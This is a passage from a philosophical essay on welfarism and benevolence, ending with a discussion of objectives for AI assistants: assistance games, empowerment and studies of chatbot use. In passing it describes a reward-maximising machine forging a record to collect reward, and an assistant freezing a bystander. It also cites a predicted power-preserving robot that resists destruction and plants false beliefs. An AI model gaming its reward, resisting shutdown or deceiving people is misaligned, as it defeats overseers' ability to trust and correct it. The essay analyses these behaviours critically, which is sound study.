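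The desire theorist could count only the wishes Ana has now. But ignoring future wishes causes trouble in other cases. In a chapter of *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, edited by Miller and Williams (1982), Richard Brandt imagines choosing a present for his son, who is about to turn twenty. From the age of 6 to 18, the boy wanted a bicycle with a strength of 10 and had no interest in Greek. Now he wants a Greek lexicon with a strength of 15, and his wish for a bicycle has fallen to 5. Some time after his birthday, his wish for the lexicon will drop to 1, while his wish for the bicycle will stay at 5. If only the wishes he has on the day count, he should get the lexicon, but if the wishes of his whole life count, he should get the bicycle. Brandt could find no plausible rule for adding up wishes over time. He preferred to count happiness, because we can add up how happy the boy will be from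 now on. A desire theorist who rules out the pill for Ana by counting only present wishes must also choose the lexicon for the boy.

### Two people who care about each other

So far Ana's glow has been a fixed amount. But if she is fond of Ben, how well she does depends on how well he does, and his welfare may depend on hers in return. Let $x_A$ be how well the evening goes for Ana apart from her concern for Ben, and $x_B$ how well it goes for Ben apart from his concern for her. If $a$ is how much she cares about his utility and $b$ how much he cares about hers, then

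$$u_A = x_A + a\,u_B, \qquad u_B = x_B + b\,u_A.$$

Each utility depends on the other, but we can substitute the second equation into the first and collect the terms in $u_A$. This gives

$$u_A = \frac{x_A + a\,x_B}{1 - ab}, \qquad u_B = \frac{x_B + b\,x_A}{1 - ab}.$$

If $x_A = 4$, $x_B = 6$ and each cares half as much about the other's utility as about their own, Ana's utility is about 9.33 and Ben's about 10.67. The total is 20, whereas it would be 10 if they were indifferent to each other. The same total can be built up in steps. The evening itself is worth 10, and their concern for each other adds half of that, or 5. Each is then glad that the other is glad, which adds 2.5, and so on, with the sum approaching 20.

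A utilitarian can't conclude from these numbers that love has doubled Ana and Ben's welfare. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when utilities that depend on one another determine a definite utility for each way of dividing things up, and when different sets of such utilities lead to the same preferences. Suppose that Ana simply adds half of Ben's 6 to her own 4, and Ben adds half of her 4 to his own 6. They would score 7 and 8, a total of 15, but would make the same choices about who should have what as they did when the total was 20. So we can't tell from their choices which total is correct. A hedonist who thinks that these are amounts of pleasure needs other evidence.

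If the evening is worth nothing to either of them apart from their concern for each other, both utilities are zero unless $ab = 1$. This is the regress of giving in algebraic form, since Ana can't enjoy Ben's enjoyment unless one of them enjoys something besides the other's enjoyment.

Caring a great deal causes further problems. With $a = b = 0.9$ the total is 100, and with 0.99 it is 1,000. When $ab$ reaches 1, the rounds never die away, and no finite utilities satisfy the equations for an enjoyable evening. If $a = b = 1$ and the evening itself is worth nothing, every pair of equal utilities satisfies them, so Ana and Ben could both be ecstatic or both be wretched, each only because the other is. When $ab$ is above 1, there are finite solutions again, but they are absurd. With $a = b = 2$ and the same enjoyable evening, Ana's utility is about −5.33 and Ben's about −4.67, and anything that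 made the evening nicer would lower both.

Bergstrom had earlier posed a puzzle about mutual love in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, where Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* argues that the turning point he found isn't peculiar to lovers, and arises wherever people aren't indifferent to each other. In the 1999 paper, Bergstrom shows that one can study well-behaved systems of this kind using dominant-diagonal matrices. Roughly, it must be possible to choose units so that a one-unit rise in everybody else's utility raises each person's own by less than one unit. For two people who wish each other well, this means that $ab$ is below 1. Ana may therefore care more about Ben than about herself, as long as he cares less about her.

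In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) use the same pair of equations and warn against taking the solved version too literally. Suppose Ana's hairdresser is fond of Ana and has never heard of Ben. In the solved equations, the hairdresser's utility depends on Ben's dinner, because the dinner makes Ana better off. That is reasonable if Ana is visibly more cheerful at her next appointment, but it would be a mistake to infer that the hairdresser wants Ben to eat well.

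The equations also leave out the wish to be the one who gives, which is the wish the argument from benevolence is about. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who share a fixed amount of food and get less out of each further mouthful. On their formula, if Ana has four fifths of a cake and $a$ is 0.5, she will gladly let Ben have more until she is down to two thirds. But she would be just as glad if a waiter gave Ben the extra cake, because her utility depends on Ben's and not on who raised it. To represent her wish to give, we would have to add a separate term for her own gift, as Andreoni did in his model of warm glow.

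### Popular people count for more

Adding up the utilities of people who care about each other gives some of them more influence over the total. For Ana and Ben,

$$u_A + u_B = \frac{(1 + b)\,x_A + (1 + a)\,x_B}{1 - ab}.$$

The more Ana cares about Ben, the more his enjoyment counts relative to hers, so being loved raises a person's weight.

A whale-watching boat has one spare seat. The trip would be worth 6 to Ben and 10 to Dan, who has just moved to town and knows nobody. But Ben has four friends, each of whom would get half as much from his enjoyment as he does. His trip is therefore worth $6 + 4 \times 3 = 18$ in total, and he gets the seat because Dan has no friends to add to his 10.

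A hedonist can deny that he has counted anything twice. If Ben comes home happy and his four friends are pleased for him, five people are enjoying themselves, and it would be odd to ignore the friends' pleasure. We reason the same way when we say that a parent's death is bad for the children as well. The result may be hard on Dan, but it follows from counting everyone's pleasure.

The complaint is more serious against a desire theorist. On her view, the friends' wish that Ben have a good time comes true even if they never hear about the trip, in which case the additional 12 units correspond to nothing anybody feels. Ben's enjoyment goes into the total once because it is his and four more times because other people want him to have it.

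Giving less weight to people whom others love could restore equality. But for each person's own enjoyment to count once, we would have to multiply Ben's utility by $1 - 4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -1$, so an improvement in his utility would count against him, to offset what his friends add. It is simpler to leave everybody's feelings about other people out of the sum and add up only the $x$ terms.

### Leaving out wishes about other people

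Ronald Dworkin defended something like this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should get. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, some residents who never swim may favour the pool because they admire athletes. If their preferences count, swimmers benefit from other people's wishes as well as their own, and Dworkin thought that this violates the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive. He also had in mind racists' preferences about who should get into law school.

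The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded only hostile preferences, such as sadism and envy. He argued that our moral commitments to people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person doesn't oblige us to help him hurt another. He later excluded friendly preferences too, because otherwise people with many well-wishers would carry more weight than people with few.

This protects Dan, but it can lead a utilitarian to choose an option that nobody prefers. Suppose Ana and Ben have a free weekend. A walk would be worth 4 to each of them, and a brass band festival would be worth 7 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Ana cares about Ben's enjoyment one and a half times as much as her own, so she scores the walk at $4 + 1.5 \times 4 = 10$ and the festival at $1.5 \times 7 = 10.5$. Both of them prefer the festival, but a utilitarian who ignores Ana's concern for Ben chooses the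 walk, because its total is 8 and the festival's is 7.

It is also unclear whether the rule excludes Ana's wish to cook. "That Ben have a good dinner" is an external preference, but "that I cook for him" is partly about something Ana wants to do. Dworkin thought that personal and external preferences are often too entangled to separate. Excluding every wish that involves another person would be far too drastic. Thomas Schwartz points out in his chapter of Miller and Williams that marrying or dissolving a business partnership is sometimes good for a person, yet neither can satisfy a preference that is only about oneself.

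### Warm glow in public policy

Governments face the same choice when they tax or subsidise gifts. Suppose a hospital ward costs 100. Funding it through taxes would add no further cost, whereas a charitable appeal would cost another 10 to run but give donors a warm glow worth 20. The appeal is better by 10 if the glow counts as welfare and worse by 10 if it doesn't.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 2006 against counting warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, as welfare. Economists may need warm glow to predict how much people will give, but it doesn't follow that a government should arrange its spending to produce more of it. Otherwise a town could have reason to underfund its hospital so that the residents can enjoy rescuing it.

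In a 1995 paper on subsidies for gifts, Louis Kaplow counted the benefits to both giver and recipient. Suppose Ana could give up something worth 3 to her in order to give Ben something worth 4, and that she gets half as much from his gain as he does. Giving would leave her worse off by 1 and Ben better off by 4. If she considers only her own utility, including her pleasure in Ben's gain, she will not give, and total utility will be 3 lower than if she did. A small subsidy would change her mind. Kaplow and Steven Shavell later gave a general reason against leaving out any part of people's utility. They argued that any way of judging policies that gives weight to something besides people's utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off, as happens in the walking weekend example.

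Kaplow and Shavell (2007) extend the same accounting to moral feelings. Their model adds the pleasure of feeling virtuous to social welfare, and subtracts the pain of guilt and the resources used to bring people up to have such feelings. Society uses these feelings mainly to discourage people from harming others and to encourage them to help. It can't tailor them to every occasion, so it has to attach the same amount of guilt or virtue to every act in a group, including some that don't need it. This fits Ana rather well. If her upbringing taught her to feel good about cooking for people, she will feel just as good on the evening when a caterer would have sufficed. A utilitarian can count that pleasure as welfare while regarding it as a side effect of a rule that usually does more good than it does here.

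Andreoni's model includes the glow in the donor's utility, which encourages economists to count it as welfare. But people can choose to give without enjoying it. In 2017 Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman published a field experiment with Salvation Army collectors at a supermarket. When the collectors said "please give" instead of just ringing their bells, donations rose sharply, but many shoppers went out of their way to avoid being asked. Some of those who gave may have been paying to end an awkward moment. If so, being asked made them worse off, and an economist who took their donations as evidence that they were better off would be wrong. The second puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* is who benefits from tax deductions for rich people's donations, and the answer depends partly on how many of those donors give without enjoying it.

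### Self-sacrifice

The desire theorist's reply assumes that it is good for Ana to get what she wants. Mark Overvold argued that this can't be true of everything people want, because if it were, nobody could sacrifice themselves. His main example, which Heathwood (2005) discusses in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, is a father who wants above all that his four sons attend an expensive college. He can't afford it, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. If the life that is best for someone is the one he most wants when fully informed, the father has done what was best for him and so has sacrificed nothing.

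Schwartz gives a less drastic case in which he and his daughter both need medical treatment, he can pay for only one treatment, and he would rather she got it. The theory he is attacking implies that her treatment is better for him than his own would be, which he calls preposterous.

Overvold's remedy, in his chapter of Miller and Williams, is to count only desires for things that couldn't happen unless the person existed at the time, and only so far as the person wants them because of their own involvement. For example, a husband may want to be the one who makes his wife happy. Overvold says that satisfying this desire is no part of the husband's interest if he has it only because he wants her to be happy, but that it does serve his interest if he has virtually no concern for her happiness apart from being the one who brings it about.

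Overvold's restriction has a strange effect on the total for the dinner. Imagine a devoted Ana, who would have no wish to cook for Ben if she didn't care whether he was pleased, and a vain Ana, who wants the credit and hardly cares whether he enjoys the food. The vain Ana's wish counts in full, so her cooking brings the total to 11. The devoted Ana's wish isn't counted. Her glow still counts, because it is her own experience, but the total is only 9. A utilitarian who adopts the restriction should therefore let Ana cook for Ben if she is vain, but send the caterer if she is devoted.

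A utilitarian may take this as a reason to reject Overvold's restriction on what counts as a person's own interest. But if Overvold is right, the restriction helps the critic. To show that welfarism is false, the critic had to show that the good of Ana's cooking is more than a benefit to her. The devoted Ana's cooking hardly benefits her at all, so anyone who still thinks it good must think it good in some other way.

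Heathwood answers Overvold without restricting anybody's desires. He thinks we should compare lives by adding up the desires each one satisfies and subtracting those it frustrates, giving more weight to desires that are stronger and last longer, rather than by asking which whole life the person prefers. The father's wish for his sons may be the strongest he has on the day he dies, but the longer life would have satisfied thousands of weaker wishes over several decades, and together these can easily outweigh it. The father knows he would have had those wishes, but this needn't move him now, just as knowing that we will be glad to have seen the dentist doesn't always get us there. He can therefore knowingly give up the life that would have been better for him, which makes his act a self-sacrifice.

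That seems a good answer for the father. (The theory in this answer is only a simple one that Heathwood uses to make the point. He prefers a theory on which only the perceived satisfaction of desires counts, which he thinks is equivalent to the best form of hedonism. On that theory, Ana does just as well if Ben hates the dinner and lies convincingly.)

The answer is harder to accept when everything happens in one evening. Heathwood imagines Emma, who could go dancing with her friends on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen. The rest of her life will be the same either way, and throughout the evening she wants to be there more than she wants to be dancing. She seems to have given up a pleasant evening for other people, but Heathwood denies that she has made any sacrifice overall, since she spent the evening doing what was most important to her. He says that anyone who objects that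 dancing would have been more fun is just assuming hedonism.

Ana's evening is like Emma's. If Ana would rather be cooking than not, and nothing later depends on it, then cooking is in her interest, even though the effort outweighs the glow. Ben would have enjoyed the caterer's dinner as much, so the whole gain from 10 to 11 is Ana's. A utilitarian can fairly say that this doesn't make her selfish, because she wasn't aiming at the benefit. But the utilitarian also has to say that the evening was better only for her, even if she and Ben agree that it was better because of what she did for him.

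## What the argument means for the objective of an artificial agent

Ana and Ben can agree that the evening was better because she cooked. A household robot can act on that judgement only if its designers have given it a way to represent who cooked. If they specify only that Ben should eat well, the robot has reason to cook the dinner itself.

Each of the three claims about benevolence points to something that designers could leave out of a robot's objective. A robot whose objective covers only how people feel ignores whether Ana was the one who pleased Ben, whether Leo grows up kind, and whether the father still loves his estranged daughter. A caterer can also consider only how people feel, but his fee and working hours limit how often he can take Ana's place. A machine that could do nearly anything for anybody at almost no cost would offer to take her place every day.

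### Who fed Ben

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, in which a program receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In the simplest design, the reward depends only on the state of the world at the end. Let $f$ be 1 if Ben has had a good dinner and 0 if he hasn't, and let the reward be

$$R = 10f.$$

Ben ends up fed whether Ana or the machine feeds him, so both outcomes score 10. Designers will probably also want the machine to save people trouble. If they subtract 3 whenever Ana ends the evening tired, her dinner scores 7 and the machine's scores 10, so the machine cooks.

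A reward on histories depends on everything that happened along the way, including who did what. Let $e$ be 1 if Ana made the effort and $g$ be 1 if she was the one who cooked. Then

$$R = 10f - 3e + 4g$$

gives 11 for Ana's dinner and 10 for the machine's. These are the desire theorist's figures, with 4 as the strength of Ana's wish, but a designer who thought that giving was good in itself could write the same formula.

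Nozick drew a similar distinction about justice. Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution of wealth is just depends only on who has how much, whereas under a historical principle it also depends on how they came to have it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith refers to Nozick's criticism of end-state principles in an essay about how powerful agents should treat those with different values.

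The distinction is less sharp for a machine than it looks, because designers can always add a record of who cooked to the description of the final state. But a machine that is rewarded according to a record can also get the reward by forging the record. If it checks for a photograph of Ana at the stove, faking the photograph is easier than waiting for her to get home. Even an honest record depends on what counts as cooking. If Ana presses a button and the machine does the rest, the same doubt arises as with Nozick's result machine. However designers define cooking, a machine that maximises its reward will look for the easiest way to meet the definition, which may be to have Ana stir the pot once.

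Leo's kindness and the father's love are easier to include, since a final state can contain them. The difficulty is how the machine might bring them about. Rewarding it for kind people gives it a reason to drug the surly neighbour to make him kind, and rewarding it for the amount of love in the world gives it a reason to make people love whoever is most convenient. Anyone who thinks a man deserves credit for kindness only if he came to it himself needs a reward defined over histories here too.

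### Maximising a social total

Designers also have to decide whose good the machine should pursue. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and carries on after learning that it makes politics much more polarised. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but the polarisation means it is not socially aligned.

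The two kinds of alignment also differ over giving. In the earlier example, the strangers with the broken-down car can cook their two dinners for their parents only if Ana gives up cooking hers. A personal assistant that ranked outcomes as Ana does would direct her to drive on, while a city traffic system that gave equal weight to everyone's cooking for their parents would direct her to stop. Both systems record who cooked, so a reward on histories isn't enough to protect Ana's giving in particular.

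Korinek and Balwit propose an ideal based on welfare economics as a benchmark. They think it is unattainable in practice, and that designers should settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes but not others. Nearly everyone would rank a good dinner above food poisoning, but people may never agree on whether a daughter's dinner is better than an equally good one from a machine. A system that followed the partial ordering would then have no instruction about who should cook. Whether Ana still cooked would depend on norms, laws and markets, which Korinek and Balwit expect to play a large role.

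A complete ranking of outcomes by total welfare is more dangerous in a powerful machine than in a philosopher. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to replace everybody with whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, because the atoms in human bodies could be used to produce more of it. He contrasts this with being nice, which he thinks involves giving some weight to what others want just because they want it, and respecting the boundaries that let them run their own lives. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money on making paperclips. A liberal may find this dreary but would still let them do it.

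A machine that respected boundaries in this way would leave Ana's kitchen alone, and its designers wouldn't need to decide whether giving is good in itself. That is a considerable advantage. But a boundary that stops others from interfering with Ana doesn't stop them from making Ben a better offer. If Ben accepts a superb dinner from the machine every night, Ana can no longer cook dinner for him, even though nobody has crossed a boundary.

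### Learning what people want

Designers may not need to write Ana's wish into the objective if the machine can learn it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share a reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it, so the robot has to learn this from what the human does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

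Suppose the robot considers two possibilities. Either Ana wants Ben to have a good dinner, or she wants to cook it herself, and it gives the second a probability of 0.2. It offers to cook, and she says no. If she only wanted Ben fed, she would refuse perhaps one offer in ten, because she distrusts its seasoning. If she wanted to cook, she would refuse nine in ten. The probability that she wants to cook is now

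$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69,$$

and a second refusal, if it is independent of the first, raises it to about 0.95. So the robot can learn that she wants to do it unaided, and it does so by a version of the substitution test. But this works only if her wish is among the possibilities it considers. If they are all about what Ben eats, two refusals teach it that Ana dislikes its recipes, and it comes back with better ones.

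The largest assistance game that researchers have solved leaves out this possibility. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines assistance games generally enough that the reward can depend on what the human and the assistant each do. But in this game, they build a house in a version of Minecraft, and the reward counts only how much closer the blocks get to the house the player has in mind, one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. In simulations, a program imitating a human player finished about 71 per cent of the house alone, placing or breaking blocks 200 times. With the assistant's help it finished about 80 per cent in 158 such actions, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, which Laidlaw and colleagues count as a success.

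The assistant works well for people who want a house, but a player who wanted to build the house herself would have trouble communicating that. When someone breaks a block, the assistant treats this as evidence that the block was in the wrong place. If she broke a correctly placed block because she had wanted to lay it herself, the assistant would presumably infer that she wanted a gap in the wall.

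People's behaviour can also mislead even a robot that considers the right possibilities. If Ana comes home tired every weekday and accepts its offer to cook, it will become confident that she doesn't care about cooking, and may never leave the cooking for Ben's birthday to her. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) criticised designers for treating whatever people choose as what they most deeply want. He simulated an agent that wanders about meeting its needs, then added attractive squares that satisfied its need for belonging only slowly. The squares hold the agent's attention for longer while its other needs go unmet, so a designer who measured only attention would think them an improvement.

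Stuart Russell, who worked on both of these assistance-game papers, offers a formula for how much people care about one another in *Human Compatible* (2019). If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are how well things go for Ana and Ben in themselves, Ana's utility is

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B,$$

where the coefficient $C_{AB}$ measures how much she cares about him. Like the earlier equations for two people who care about each other, this leaves out who does the helping, so a robot could learn the coefficient exactly and still have no idea that Ana wants to cook. (Adding up such utilities for a whole population also brings back the double counting of people with many friends.)

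Exaggeration can also mislead a robot that serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches people choose and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person has some reason to exaggerate what she wants or to pretend to want something else. But because people act first, they have to give up some of their own payoff to pretend. For example, if Ana's sister pretends to love cooking to keep Ana out of the kitchen, she may have to spend several Sundays making soup.

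### Preserving what people can do

Some researchers doubt that learning people's wishes is a safe basis for assistance, because machines also change what people wish for. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people could lose control over their lives even if an AI assistant was truthful and never coerced them. They supported this with simple simulations of an assistant recommending actions. They proposed giving machines a separate objective of preserving people's agency, whether or not people currently wanted it preserved.

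The proposal needs a measure of agency, and the usual one is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. A person's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that her actions could carry about what happens next. In symbols, if $A$ is her action and $S'$ the resulting state,

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions.

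Suppose that Ana can make any of eight dinners, and always gets the one she sets out to make. Knowing what she did then identifies one outcome in eight, which takes three yes-or-no questions, so her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a machine serves lasagne whatever she does, only one outcome is possible and her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Now suppose that the machine respects her choice half the time and otherwise picks one of the eight dinners at random. She gets the dinner she chose with probability 9/16 and each of the others with probability 1/16, and her empowerment is

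$$3 - \left(\tfrac{9}{16}\log_2\tfrac{16}{9} + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{16}\log_2 16\right) \approx 0.78 \text{ bits.}$$

She still gets what she chose more than half the time, but she has lost nearly three quarters of her empowerment.

An assistant that maximised Ana's empowerment wouldn't need to know what she wanted. It would have a reason not to serve lasagne every night even if lasagne was her favourite. But her empowerment is 3 bits whether she can cook any of eight dinners herself or have an obedient robot make any of them on request. Maximising empowerment would protect her power to decide what Ben eats, whereas the giving claim is about what she does for him.

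Maximising Ana's empowerment could also protect her influence at Ben's expense. She has no influence over whether Ben eats if the robot always makes sure he does, but she has one bit of influence if it lets him go hungry unless she feeds him. A robot could likewise maximise Mrs Fidget's empowerment, with her approval, by keeping her family helpless. A designer can avoid this by counting Ben's empowerment as well as Ana's, but then has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

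Researchers have since used empowerment to train assistants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a method of increasing the influence of a person's actions without estimating what that person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write programs. They reasoned that when a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, typing them gives her little influence over how the program turns out. They therefore trained the assistant to supply text only as long as another model could predict it well enough, and then to stop and let her decide.

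The 18 programmers who tried the assistant preferred it to a standard one 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, its success rate was nearly three times that of an assistant trained only to imitate human code. The user study was small, but programmers evidently like an assistant that stops when it should.

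In a kitchen, such an assistant would chop the onions and leave Ana to decide about the fennel, which may be exactly what she wants. But some predictable acts are important, and an assistant trained by this method would take those over first. For example, it would read a girl the same story her father reads her every night, and write the "love" that usually ends a letter home.

Helping one person can also leave another with less influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that moved boxes about a small grid to help one user, while a bystander tried to reach squares of his own. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives. In 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant and the objective, the bystander ended up with less influence than he would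 have had beside an assistant that acted at random.

The worst result came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander and tried to infer the user's goal. It froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user. The same assistant did the least damage when it maximised the user's empowerment instead. But under that objective, another assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up occupying the square the bystander was trying to reach.

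Yang and colleagues also tried adding the user's empowerment to the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this increased his influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer of her goals. We don't know whether assistants would also reduce a bystander's influence outside a small grid. If they did, Ana's robot might shut her sister in the pantry to clear the worktop for Ana.

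Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more elaborate way of combining people's power. Their measure, also in bits, depends on how many goals a person could attain, allowing for her mistakes and for what the robot will do. They then combine people's power so that those with least count for most. If $I_i$ is person $i$'s power in bits, the total is

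$$P = -\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i},$$

where a larger $\xi$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. Suppose that $\xi$ is 2 and four people have one bit each. If one of them loses his only bit, nothing the robot does for the other three can make up for it, however powerful they become. A utilitarian sum would allow the loss if the others gained enough.

Their robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and would offer people many options without overwhelming them. It might also resist being destroyed, and might give people false beliefs about one another when this helped them coordinate. Nobody has yet tested these theoretical predictions on people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had earlier cautiously suggested that an objective of this kind might be safer than maximising utility directly.

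Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states that a person would like the world to be in. Ana's goal "that Ben has a good dinner" qualifies, but "that I cook for Ben" qualifies only if the states include who cooked. The objective also doesn't by itself discourage people from depending on the robot. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might one day start acting at random or working against people's power, which would give it a reason to make sure people could manage without it. Ana would then keep her skill as a cook in case the robot broke down. She might be glad of that, but she could keep up the skill without cooking for anyone.

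### What assistants do to people now

People already let machines do personal things for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with the assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Another model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale. Its ratings were within one step of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, though that is a fairly lenient test on such a short scale.

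Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were romantically involved with, and sent the assistant's words nearly unchanged. The assistant even told them which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted sending such messages and said "it wasn't me".

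Sharma and colleagues found clear signs that people had acted against their values in only 0.018 per cent of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since people rarely return to an assistant to say they regret taking its advice. People also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with at least a moderate risk, so a developer who trained an assistant on approval alone might make the problem worse.

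Sharma and colleagues don't treat all delegation as a loss. In their view, people who rely on satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars aren't disempowered. A man who asks an assistant to write to his landlord has probably lost nothing either. But if he wants to tell his wife what she means to him and sends her somebody else's sentences, he may please her without doing what he wanted. The researchers can't tell how many people had such a wish, because they saw only the conversations.

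Companion chatbots are more relevant to the loving claim, since they offer attention and affection without another person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI report on a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

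People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, which was the clearest pattern in the trial. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and it used ChatGPT, which is a general assistant rather than a product designed for companionship. It didn't measure whether people loved anyone, and someone could feel less lonely because a chatbot always replies warmly to him but still have nobody to care about.

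Lehman hoped machines could help with this in a different way. He took from psychotherapy the idea that love is partly a practical skill, that of supporting another person's growth, and suggested that machines could practise it without having or imitating feelings. Developers have since adopted some similar aims. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support and also help him find other sources. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should support people's ties with others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

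The test of what a person would endorse on reflection resembles the second step of the argument from benevolence, which counts only the wishes that survive reflection. The test gives an assistant a reason to respect Ana's wish to write Ben's birthday card herself. But Ana may not mention that wish when she asks for a draft, and may not have noticed it. The assistant could ask whether she would like some ideas instead of a draft. These documents also state developers' aims, which is not evidence that they have achieved them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of one small part of those aims, in which a simulated student asks for guidance but asks not to be told the answer. An assistant scores well if it gives real help without revealing the answer. The student has said what she wants, so this task is much easier than guessing what Ana wants.

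### Asking one another to do without machines

Suppose that machines become better than people at everything, so that nobody needs Ana to do anything. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that people could still give one another purposes. For example, Ben might want Ana to make him dinner by her own efforts. If she cares about what he wants, she has a reason to cook even though a machine could make a better dinner, because a dinner made by a machine wouldn't satisfy his wish.

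A utilitarian can welcome this. If Ben is glad that Ana cooked, her cooking raises total welfare even when it takes her some effort. A robot that serves Ben also has a reason to record who cooked, because his wish is about the meal's history as well as its taste.

The proposal raises some of the same problems that giving did. If Ben wants a home-made dinner only so that Ana will have something to do, and she makes it only because he wants it, it is hard to see what either gains. The proposal works better if he would enjoy a meal from her for its own sake, as many fathers would. Such wishes can also be a burden. If a father wanted his daughter to wash his shirts by hand every week, he would be giving her a purpose, but she would be right to buy him a washing machine instead. An artificial agent that maximised the number of purposes people have might also encourage them to demand as much as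 possible of each other.

Bostrom's proposal also covers fewer cases than the giving claim. It depends on what Ben wants, whereas under the giving claim Ana may want to cook for him, perhaps as a surprise, even if he doesn't mind who cooks.

### When the machine helps better

Utilitarians have a serious objection to any objective that reserves giving for humans. Machines may be better at helping in many tasks, and where they are, more people die if they are held back.

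Suppose that a million people each sort a parent's pills, and that one in 200 makes a dangerous mistake each year. A machine would make such a mistake for one parent in 2,000. If a tenth of the mistakes are fatal, 450 more parents die each year because their children want to do the sorting themselves. The added risk to each parent is only 0.045 per cent a year. A parent who would otherwise live another twenty years loses about three days of life on average for each year that his child sorts the pills. Ana might hardly notice a risk that small, but a designer who sets an objective for a million households is responsible for all 450 deaths.

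The critic can accept this without giving up the argument, just as Ana can let the lifeguard rescue Ben. Ana can let the machine sort his pills and then bring them to him herself with a cup of tea. Utilitarians can add that machines that do the dangerous work leave people more time for the rest.

They can also ask about people like Dan, who has just moved to town and knows nobody. If a machine held back from cooking so that friends and relatives could do it, Dan would go hungry. Any objective that gives weight to human giving must therefore let the machine help when nobody else will. Otherwise governments could use the value of giving as an excuse to cut the help that people without families depend on.

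The argument therefore covers only tasks in which the recipient will be all right whoever does them, such as cooking a birthday dinner, writing a letter or sitting with someone who is getting better. The wish to give also showed most clearly in tasks of this kind in the experiments. The argument does not cover surgery or famine relief, though someone may still want to hold the patient's hand.

Studies of robots provide a little evidence about what help people want from machines. Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed older people where they lived and found that they wanted robots for physical help more than for company or care. Ben might well be happy for a robot to carry the shopping and still want Ana to visit. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people using robots to eat or move around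 wanted to take control at certain points.

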